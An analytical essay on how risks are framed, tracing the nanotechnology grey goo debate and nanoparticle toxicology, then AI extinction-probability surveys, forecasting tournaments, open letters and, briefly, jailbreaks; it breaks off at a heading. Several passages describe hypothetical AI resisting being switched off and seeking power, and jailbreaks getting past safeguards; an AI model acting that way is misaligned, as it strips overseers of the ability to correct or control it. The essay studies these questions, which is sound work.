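The uproar was smaller than it may sound. *Imagining nanotechnology* (Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues, 2005) found only 110 articles on nanotechnology in the *New York Times* and 66 in the London *Independent* between 1990 and 2003. Both newspapers discussed risks more in 2003 than in 2002, and most of the increase came from *Prey*, Prince Charles, and a report by the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation.

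### Why most researchers dismissed grey goo

The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler could not work. He said its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to place a single atom precisely and too sticky to let it go. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells assemble molecules all the time, so assemblers must be possible in principle. The two argued again in a chemistry magazine in December 2003. Rip and van Amerom consider the exchange partly inconclusive, but many American scientists, officials and business people treated it as a victory for Smalley.

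They had reasons beyond chemistry for wanting him to win. In 2000 the United States had started a large federal research programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and people with very different ideas of nanotechnology were competing for its money. Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, observes that the initiative protected itself from the charge of spending taxpayers' money on fantasies by keeping its distance from Drexler's machines. In 2003 a bill in Congress called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible. Nanoscientists protested, and the final law instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already knew. In 2006 the physicist Richard Jones called Drexler "the name that can't be spoken in polite society".

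A financial motive does not make the dismissal wrong, and the case against grey goo did not depend on Smalley. If he was right that nobody could build an assembler, grey goo was impossible, but even a working assembler would need an endless supply of suitable food to produce it. Drexler himself came to emphasise this gap between building an assembler and producing grey goo. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that factories could make things molecule by molecule without any machine that copied itself, and that this would be simpler and more efficient. They also argued, in the University of Toronto Magazine's summary, that the chemicals in nature are too varied for a replicator to feed on everything, as the difference between a dandelion and a lion suggests. They did not claim that the laws of physics ruled out a runaway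 replicator, but they thought military misuse was a more immediate threat.

Journalists reported the paper as a recantation. Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and diverted attention from serious matters such as strategic competition. The broader idea of building with molecules survived but was no longer linked to his name. In 2007 a British research council gave £2.5 million to a project to invent a machine that builds materials molecule by molecule.

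### What the critics were objecting to

News reports traced Prince Charles's worries partly to *The Big Down*, a report the ETC Group published in January 2003. According to the group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince*, only four of the report's 80 pages concerned molecular manufacturing, the process that might lead to grey goo. The other subjects included the effects of tiny particles on health and the environment, job losses, damage to national economies, and the danger that a few firms would monopolise the technology.

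In July 2004, Prince Charles wrote in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology* that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He asked who would lose when new products displaced old ones, and whether the gap between rich and poor nations would widen. He also asked who would bear the risks, who would be liable if things went wrong, and whether companies might end up with patents on nature.

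The ETC Group was less consistent. Rip and van Amerom found that the group had listed grey goo as a possible concern in 2003 and criticised the industry for dismissing it, but in July 2004 denied ever having mentioned it. They suspect that both the group and the prince used the scenario to attract attention and dropped it once they no longer needed it. This is plausible for the group but harder to believe of the prince, who says that the phrase came from the newspapers.

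Opponents of GM crops had faced a committee that could hear only arguments about safety. Critics of nanotechnology had no such limit and published their economic and political objections from the start, so grey goo was not a disguise for those objections. Newspapers reduced a long list of concerns to the most vivid one, which defenders of nanotechnology also found the easiest to ridicule. When the ETC Group searched the internet in 2004, it found that most references to grey goo came from promoters and scientists worried that the public would believe in it. The group had an interest in that result, but it fits what scientists and ministers were saying at the time.

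### How nanoparticles became the recognised risk

Concern about particles predates the headlines about grey goo. A familiar material can behave differently when its particles are only nanometres across, which is why manufacturers want such particles and why a good safety record at ordinary sizes may not apply to them. In January 2002 the reinsurance company Munich Re raised general concerns about risk and got little response. In March scientists at Rice University in Texas told the US Environmental Protection Agency that engineered nanomaterials might accumulate in the human body. In July the ETC Group proposed that companies stop making these materials until more was known.

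The first response was denial. In July 2003, Greenpeace UK published a fairly mild report that did not call for a moratorium. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an American trade group, called the report "industrial terrorism".

By then the British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, the national academies for science and engineering, to study nanotechnology's opportunities and uncertainties. It made the request in June 2003, two months after the *Mail on Sunday* story. The minister's foreword to HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005) gives the aim as a regulatory system that "will address public concerns" while letting the technology develop. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big companies, thought Sainsbury had wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists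 declare nanotechnology safe.

Anthony Seaton, a specialist in lung disease on the working group, described its reasoning in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009), a collection of reflections five years later. The physicists could deal with grey goo from first principles, but nobody could do the same for particles because scientists understood too little about how they interact with human cells. So the group looked for materials that had already harmed people. It compared carbon nanotubes, which are thin cylinders of carbon, to asbestos, and rounder particles to air pollution. Both asbestos and air pollution were known to cause harm when inhaled, which gave toxicologists something definite to test.

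The academies' report, published on 29 July 2004, recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, that industry avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible, and that Britain set up a research centre to study them. Several of its 21 recommendations concerned social and ethical questions. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a summary of the report, places the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles in "one small area of nanotechnologies".

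That small area soon became the main subject. The reinsurer Swiss Re had already compared nanotubes with asbestos in May 2004, and Rip and van Amerom date the irreversible shift to that report. Munich Re had found no audience in 2002, but by 2004 campaigners, toxicologists and governments were paying attention. An insurer with money at stake was also hard to dismiss as a scaremonger. In October 2004 Rice University started an international council on the risks of nanoparticles, with DuPont, L'Oréal and Unilever among the founding sponsors, and the NanoBusiness Alliance also joined. The American congressman Sherwood Boehlert had implied in 2003 that Greenpeace held an extreme position, but by 2005 he was calling for more money for risk research.

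### How the agenda became fixed, and what it shut out

In Rip and van Amerom's account, no single person or body chose the new agenda. The industry conceded that particles might be dangerous and its critics stopped warning about grey goo, so the two sides could work together on a problem both accepted. Working groups, conferences, reporting schemes and consultancies grew up around that problem, and anyone who wanted to discuss something else then had to compete with an established programme. Rip and van Amerom think the shift was irreversible by 2006. They rely partly on newsletters, blogs and their own experience among nanotechnologists, so their account is an informed history rather than a test of causes, but the changes of position they document are hard to dispute.

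Molecular manufacturing disappeared from the official agenda, and American programmes on nanotechnology ethics did not study its possible harms. Other topics faded without anyone refuting them, including a possible new arms race and a "nano-divide" between rich and poor countries, which participants in early workshops had raised. Later discussions of nanotubes covered their safety but seldom what they should be used for. Governments and companies began to speak of "responsible innovation", but in practice this meant transparency, some public consultation and, for industry, safe handling.

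The critics noticed the change as it happened. In the ETC Group's *The Precautionary Prince II* (2004), its director, Pat Mooney, complained that 26 governments had just met in Washington to discuss nanotechnology and had focused on environmental safety rather than monopolies, privacy or military uses. He added that whoever owned the technology would also influence the safety rules. Yet the group had helped narrow the debate itself. Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (2004) reported that the group demanded a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles that same week because so few toxicological studies existed.

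Two contributors to the Responsible Nano Forum's collection disagree about why toxicity dominated public discussion. Jones blames Britain for failing to make the small, focused investment in toxicology early on, as the academies had recommended. This left the question open, and it crowded out discussion of the longer-term consequences. David Santillo of Greenpeace blames the people in charge, who in his experience wanted only "a highly technical debate" about how to make nanotechnology happen. If Jones is right, earlier toxicology research would have allowed more discussion of the larger questions. Santillo has some evidence for his view. He went through the 21 recommendations and saw little sign that anyone had seriously taken up the social and ethical ones. But British funders did run public dialogues, and Jones says that one on healthcare was beginning to influence which research received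 money.

### The money

Nanoparticle safety received more attention than funding. The consultancy Lux Research forecast in 2004 that governments would spend $4.6 billion on nanotechnology in a single year, split about equally among North America, Europe and Asia. Prince Charles cited an estimate that only 5% of the European Union's nanotechnology research money went to environmental, social and ethical questions. The EU later funded several programmes on hazards, and American research on health and environmental effects also grew, but Rip and van Amerom describe risk research after 2004 as a small percentage of nanotechnology budgets. The American nanotechnology initiative alone had received more than $14 billion by 2011.

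These figures do not show whether toxicology's share rose after the academies reported. The European 5% includes ethics and social research, and spending that grows only as fast as the total budget stays the same share of it.

Seaton says that the British government set aside almost no new money for research on hazards, and by 2009 the country still had no dedicated centre. He and other researchers, who already held grants for work on air pollution and asbestos, formed a network without specific funding. The industry's trade association later arranged a £3.7 million testing programme with the environment ministry. Rob Aitken, who directed a nanotechnology safety service in Edinburgh, said in 2009 that researchers still lacked basic facts about doses, safe exposure levels and where particles go in the body.

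### The public revolt that did not come

Many researchers expected the public to turn on nanotechnology as it had turned on GM food. Rip studied this expectation in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). By a folk theory he means a generalisation that people act on without checking it systematically, such as the belief that the public greets every new technology with "wow" and later recoils with "yuck". Rip doubted that even genetic modification had followed this course. Jones explains in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, that Rip concluded researchers were projecting onto the public a far greater fear than any survey had measured. Rip called this "nanophobia-phobia", and his most telling example was researchers' widespread dread of a film version of *Prey*.

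The surveys support him. In 2002 and early 2003, Gaskell and colleagues asked people how they expected nanotechnology to affect their way of life over the next 20 years.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| It will improve it | 50% | 29% |
| It will have no effect | 12% | 12% |
| It will make things worse | 4% | 6% |
| Don't know | 35% | 53% |

The interviewers finished before the headlines of April 2003, so their results cannot show the effect of those headlines. But later surveys found much the same mood. *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield, 2011) reports on a review of 22 studies from 2002 to 2009. Just over half of respondents knew nothing about nanotechnology. In seven of the nine surveys that compared risks with benefits, more people expected the benefits to outweigh the risks than the reverse, but on average 44% were unsure.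 With so many people uninformed or unsure, opinion could easily change.

People's views of nanotechnology changed when they had time to think about it. Macnaghten (2010), in *Researching technoscientific concerns in-the-making*, held discussions with five groups in Manchester and London in 2005. Each group met twice for two hours and did its own research in between. Participants typically knew little at first, became enthusiastic about medical uses, and ended up doubting that anyone could govern the technology. One group of mothers liked the idea of anti-wrinkle creams with nanoparticles until they heard that the health effects were uncertain. One woman then said she would not touch the stuff if someone paid her. When she suggested that companies should keep such products off the market until they knew more, another woman replied that there was too much money in it. Their worry about toxicity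 was real, and it led them to worry about commercial power as well.

Few of the groups' concerns were specific to nanotechnology. Participants talked about inequality, the pace of change, invisible threats to the body, and powerful organisations that withhold information from the public. Macnaghten may have encouraged some of these concerns by showing the groups material about technology running out of control, though he also showed them more hopeful visions. Still, the results suggest that researchers were wrong about what the public feared in 2003 but had some reason to think people could become uneasy.

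Pidgeon and colleagues offer several explanations for why it did not. Nanotechnology had no large accident, and the press rarely covered its risks. When it did, scientists were usually the ones raising them. Environmental groups stayed in the discussion instead of campaigning against the whole field. People who knew nothing about nanotechnology tended to judge it as they judged new technology in general, which they mostly liked. Seaton partly credits the academies' report, which he thinks reduced anxiety before the two sides had settled into fixed positions.

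Some firms also took the word "nano" off their labels or withdrew the products, so shoppers had less to object to. Much may have depended on luck. In April 2006 a German bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano made people ill. Investigators blamed the aerosol, and the product may have contained no nanomaterial. If the particles had been responsible, nanotechnology might have had its first public scandal. Nobody can say which of these explanations mattered most, since they all applied at once.

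### Whether grey goo led to useful toxicology

For a fanciful scenario to have produced real research, the headlines must have led to the academies' report, and the report must have led to experiments. The evidence for the second step is good, because it comes directly from people who did the work. Ken Donaldson, a toxicologist at the University of Edinburgh, says that Seaton's section of the report raised a clear question for his group and others, which was whether nanotubes can act like asbestos. To answer it, Donaldson, Seaton and others put nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice in a 2008 pilot study and found that long ones had effects like those of asbestos. Seaton was already an asbestos specialist, though, and might have pursued the question without the report.

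The evidence for the first step is weaker. The government commissioned the study two months after the headlines, Rip and van Amerom think the prince's intervention contributed, and Seaton remembers grey goo as part of the atmosphere. But scientists at Rice, Munich Re and the ETC Group had all raised the risks of nanomaterials in 2002, and Congress heard testimony in April 2003 on the need to study them, so research on particles would probably have happened without the grey goo scare. Fear of grey goo may have brought forward the British inquiry, and so the experiments in Edinburgh, by a year or two.

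Those experiments were useful mainly to people who work with nanotubes. By 2009 engineered nanoparticles were not known to have harmed anyone, although diseases like those caused by asbestos can take decades to appear. Donaldson said the answer to Seaton's question was still unclear. Seaton had been less keen than most of the working group to ask for large sums. He wrote that a body that examines one issue will always want more money for it, and that a medical funder would have to rank a theoretical risk from nanoparticles well below pandemics, brain disease or alcohol. He still wanted inspectors to check every site that made or used nanotubes and, if necessary, to post a notice warning of "asbestos-like materials in use".

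## How extinction probabilities are produced and what the public hears in them

Most nanoscientists dismissed grey goo as fantasy, but many of the people who build artificial intelligence say that it might kill everyone, and some of them put a number on it. This number, called p(doom) for "probability of doom", is a person's stated chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The estimates cover almost the whole possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero.

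All extinction probabilities are judgements. Nobody can calculate them the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, because there are no past cases to count. Researchers collect these judgements in surveys and forecasting tournaments, and some people announce their own.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered them $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly worried people. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey had covered only two conferences and drawn 738 replies.

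The survey asked everyone to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly everyone also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random.

| What the question asked about | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean | 2023: gave at least 10% |
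|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% | 41% |

The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016, according to the journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025).

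The three direct questions all asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers therefore already reflect fear of losing control, since a researcher who expects people to survive but lose all say over their future would count that outcome too. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes that calling the results a "risk of extinction" can mislead. She sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

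Some critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers this well by pointing out that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%, and that only about 10% of all respondents called it a particular interest. But a guess from someone who has hardly considered a question is not worth much, and Field found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety.

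The wording also affected the answers. Respondents' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain the gap of about 70 years, and they warn that AI experts are not experts in forecasting.

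### Medians, means and shares

Suppose that ten researchers estimate the probability of extinction, in per cent, as 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 80. The median is 5 and the mean is 13.9. A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk, that researchers on average see a 14% risk, or that four in ten see at least a 10% risk.

These summaries respond differently to a change in the answers. If the gloomiest researcher says 20% instead of 80%, the mean falls to 7.9% and the other summaries stay the same. If the two who said 10% say 9% instead, the share giving at least 10% drops from four in ten to two in ten, while the mean barely changes. Counting answers of "more than 10%" instead of "at least 10%" also changes the share, because people tend to give round numbers. Only two of the ten researchers say more than 10%. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for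 the same results.

Rounding also explains an oddity in the real survey. The median probability given for extinction caused by losing control of AI was 10%, while the median for extinction caused by AI in any way was 5%, even though the second includes the first and so must be at least as likely. On the question about losing control, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% on the general question. Because people rounded their answers, this gap of four percentage points was enough to double the median, as one share was just above half and the other just below.

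### Experts and superforecasters

The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a forecasting tournament that lasted from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on particular dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions about events in the next year or two. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them, and the institute gave prizes for good reasoning.

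The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The 29 AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause this by 2100, and the 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%.

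The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to pay the cost of reaching them. People would also defend themselves. The more worried forecasters replied that there are many possible methods, that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that it could have a motive, such as preventing people from switching it off. The two groups also disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive, but this explains only part of the gap. When the institute asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (These figures cover only the people who answered a later questionnaire.)

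The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Their success may reflect good judgement, or only that superforecasters know how other superforecasters think.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the tournament, reports that few people changed their minds, although the institute paid them to persuade each other. The experts were an unusual group, as about 42% of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been especially open to unusual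 ideas.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower figure because of their record. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve on three standard tests, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Both gave higher risks when they assumed that powerful AI would arrive, so by their own reasoning their 2022 figures may be too low.

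### The newest figures

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel of experts about AI catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the same experts' median chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 under two conditions. The median is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. An expert who held both views and thought those two futures equally likely, with nothing in between, would give an overall chance of 6%. A newspaper could print any of these figures, but all three are chances of losing more than a tenth of humanity, not of extinction. They are also not comparable with the 12% from 2022, which came from a different panel and did not depend on a stated pace of progress.

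The forecasters gave much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public thought it less likely, at 35%.

Other recent figures vary with who answers. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper since updated, reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median answer to a version of the AI Impacts question, before the event, was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023. People who attend an event about AI risk are not a typical group. The audience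 also chose from bands instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

Researchers' views on policy may have moved too. In 2023, 35% of those who answered the AI Impacts survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The surveys asked different questions, so any change is hard to measure. Researchers might also want a slowdown for reasons other than extinction.

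### What the headlines left out

*New Scientist* headlined its January 2024 report on the AI Impacts survey with a 5% chance that AI would make humans extinct. The magazine used the median, the least alarming of the usual summaries, but its headline left out disempowerment. The year before, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had opened a widely watched talk by saying that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from our inability to control AI. That figure came from the 162 people who had answered the question about control in 2022. They were randomly selected from the survey's respondents, which makes the small sample less of a concern. But Harris and Raskin had picked the question wording that produced the highest median, and they too left out disempowerment.

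The conditions attached to these estimates disappeared even faster in September 2026. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote online that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 24 million views within days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Anthropic's head of alignment science, whose field is making AI systems do what people intend, added that his own estimate was more than 10% "within the next decade". The exchange brought p(doom) to general readers, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported rising interest in the term.

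Coverage soon changed the date or dropped the probability. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the statement accurately but then restates it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030, which shortens ten years to about four. The summary line of *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) says AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade" but gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether the speaker meant 1% or 90%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could lose control of AI without dying out, but the headline mentions only extinction.

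The Tom's Hardware headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* was more precise, keeping both the number and the ten-year period. But "could" literally refers to what AI will be able to do, whereas p(doom) is an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is to happen.

### The open letters

Open letters have also shaped what people hear, and none of the main ones gives a probability. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter calling for research on how to make AI reliable and beneficial while avoiding "potential pitfalls". Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking. The letter did not mention extinction, and the accompanying list of research topics included jobs, law and ethics as well as the control of very capable machines.

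The institute's letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and develop minds that might eventually replace us. It also said that such decisions should not be left to unelected technology leaders, so it stated the complaint about corporate power openly, alongside the fear of being replaced.

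Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first signers, more than 350 according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The center explained the choice on the signing page. It wrote that people were already discussing many urgent risks from AI, but that experts found it difficult to speak openly about the most severe ones. It said a short statement would make that easier and show how many others shared the concern. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. He also said publicly that bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and malicious use were important, and that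 society could deal with several risks at once.

The organisers therefore chose a narrow claim, much as the organisers of Asilomar had chosen a narrow agenda. A single sentence without a number or a date could attract people who disagreed about almost everything else. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, as could someone who put it at 50% or someone who worried more about surveillance. This made the statement effective, but it also means that readers can infer little from the list of names about how likely the signers thought extinction was, or whether it was their main worry.

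The AI Impacts survey from later that year shows how common the other worries were among researchers. Of the 1,345 who rated a list of dangers, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people and 71% for worsening inequality.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. This time the introduction listed the other fears, including economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control, with extinction at the end. The statement also addressed who should decide, by requiring public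 support.

### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

Some critics think talk of extinction is really about something else. In *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer (2025) start with the simplest version of this view, that such talk is marketing, and think it is partly right. Saying that a product might destroy humanity makes it sound very powerful, and makes complaints about energy use, discrimination or lost work look minor by comparison. But they think marketing cannot explain why stories of extinction grip people who have nothing to sell.

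To explain that, Blix and Glimmer turn to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said in an interview that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", by which he meant the fear that capitalism will use technology against people. They argue that a company that owns an oil well has to produce oil from it because the company must make a profit, and a chief executive who decides otherwise will soon lose the job. The machinery therefore seems to have a will of its own, although the will belongs to nobody in particular. People find this hard to imagine, so they look for someone in charge. When chatbots arrive, people cannot help imagining a mind behind the words. To guess what such a mind would want, they draw on capitalism, the only self-driving machinery they know, and assume that the mind would always want more.

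Blix and Glimmer's main example is a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only aim is to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into them. They read it as a story about a business. They also expect people's nightmares to differ by class. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, owns technology and is unlikely to have it used against him, while the dockworkers and scriptwriters who went on strike over automation had good reason to fear it would be used against them.

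Blix and Glimmer call their idea a suspicion, and they support it by interpreting stories rather than testing what people believe. It may well partly explain why extinction stories appeal to the public, but it fits the researchers who supply the numbers less well. Unlike the opponents of GM crops, AI researchers were free to talk about inequality or authoritarian rule, and most said these deserved serious concern. The argument behind the paper clip story also does not depend on profit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the story to illustrate the claim that a sufficiently capable machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. If that is right, it applies equally to a machine owned by a government or a charity.

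### People who mean the number literally

Many people who give a p(doom) reach it by reasoning through the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate Hadshar lists among the rivals to the tournament's, did so in steps. He gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically by 2070, and an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to use them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than ones that are merely attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some systems will then seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he could multiply them, and 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 is about 14%. Two further steps, at 40% and 95%, reduced the chance of a permanent catastrophe for humanity to about 5%. He later raised this to more than 10%. That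 change shows how unstable the total is, and critics can dispute any of the steps, but his estimate rests on an argument about machines and the people who deploy them.

Some people have also acted on their estimates. Coxon gave up his job, and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people at AI companies were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press. Immediately after winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he was worried about extinction and partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Such choices are good evidence that people sincerely believe their estimates, but not that the estimates are correct.

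Yet distrust of companies and a literal fear of extinction often go together. In the same series of posts, Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Forecasters in the 2022 tournament who estimated higher risks argued that AI developers' interests differ from humanity's and that competition leaves too little money for safety. For them, corporate power is a reason to expect a disaster, just as weak regulators were a reason to doubt GM food for people who remembered the BSE crisis. Chiang may be right that they fear what companies will do with AI, but they can still mean their estimates of extinction literally.

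### Whether the estimates can guide policy

Even a small probability of extinction has large consequences if taken literally. Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. Gowers, a Fields medallist, does not claim to know how large the risk is, and he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new safety institute because he did not know how worried to be. The argument depends on whether anyone can know that a given piece of research lowers the risk by a thousandth rather than a billionth.

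The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can estimate the probability of AI extinction reliably enough to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government needs reasons that citizens can check before it restricts what people do. Insurers can base their estimates on past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. AI extinction has no comparable past events and no accepted theory, so forecasters have only their personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting probabilities as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

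They add that a good record on ordinary questions does not show skill at forecasting very rare events. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that does not happen loses 0.01 squared, or 0.0001 points. Someone who gives it a one-in-a-million chance loses practically nothing. The first forecast is 10,000 times higher, but the scores are almost identical, and it could take centuries of results to tell the two forecasters apart.

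The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of nearly a million when it first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal considers extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused. This would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

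AI Impacts doubts that its figures are so fragile. A researcher who meant one in a million would presumably have entered 0 or 1 per cent, not 5, and those who had thought most about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. Grace also argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because leaving a technology alone means betting that it is safe enough. Even rough guesses disprove the once common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

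That last point is the most defensible use of the surveys, because it does not require the guesses to be accurate. It justifies investigating the danger but does not determine how much to spend or what to ban. If nobody can show that the risk is 10%, nobody can show that it is negligible either. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they recommend policies that would do good whether the risk is large or small. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead asks how high the probability would have to be before the expected economic growth was no longer worth the risk. This makes it possible to discuss the decision without first agreeing on the figure.

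People who disagree about the probability of extinction can sometimes agree on what to do about it. At the end of the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. The experts' estimate of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', but both groups gave AI the largest share. They did the same when they assigned 100 new researchers. But when they had $50 billion to divide from scratch, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

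## What jailbreaks and other AI failures show and what they are taken to show

AI systems often fail in smaller ways, and people treat those failures as evidence about the danger of extinction, which nobody can observe in advance. The most familiar failure is the jailbreak, an input that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block. Language models pick up hazardous knowledge from their training text. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests rather than remove that knowledge, and many add filters that check users' inputs and the model's answers.

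A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard failed on one input but gives little evidence of how often the safeguard fails. If a safeguard stops 9,999 attempts out of 10,000, a million attempts will still produce about 100 failures, and anyone can post one of them online. People often take a jailbreak to prove also that serious harm will follow, that the model has bad aims, and that nobody controls the technology.

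### Harm, aims and control

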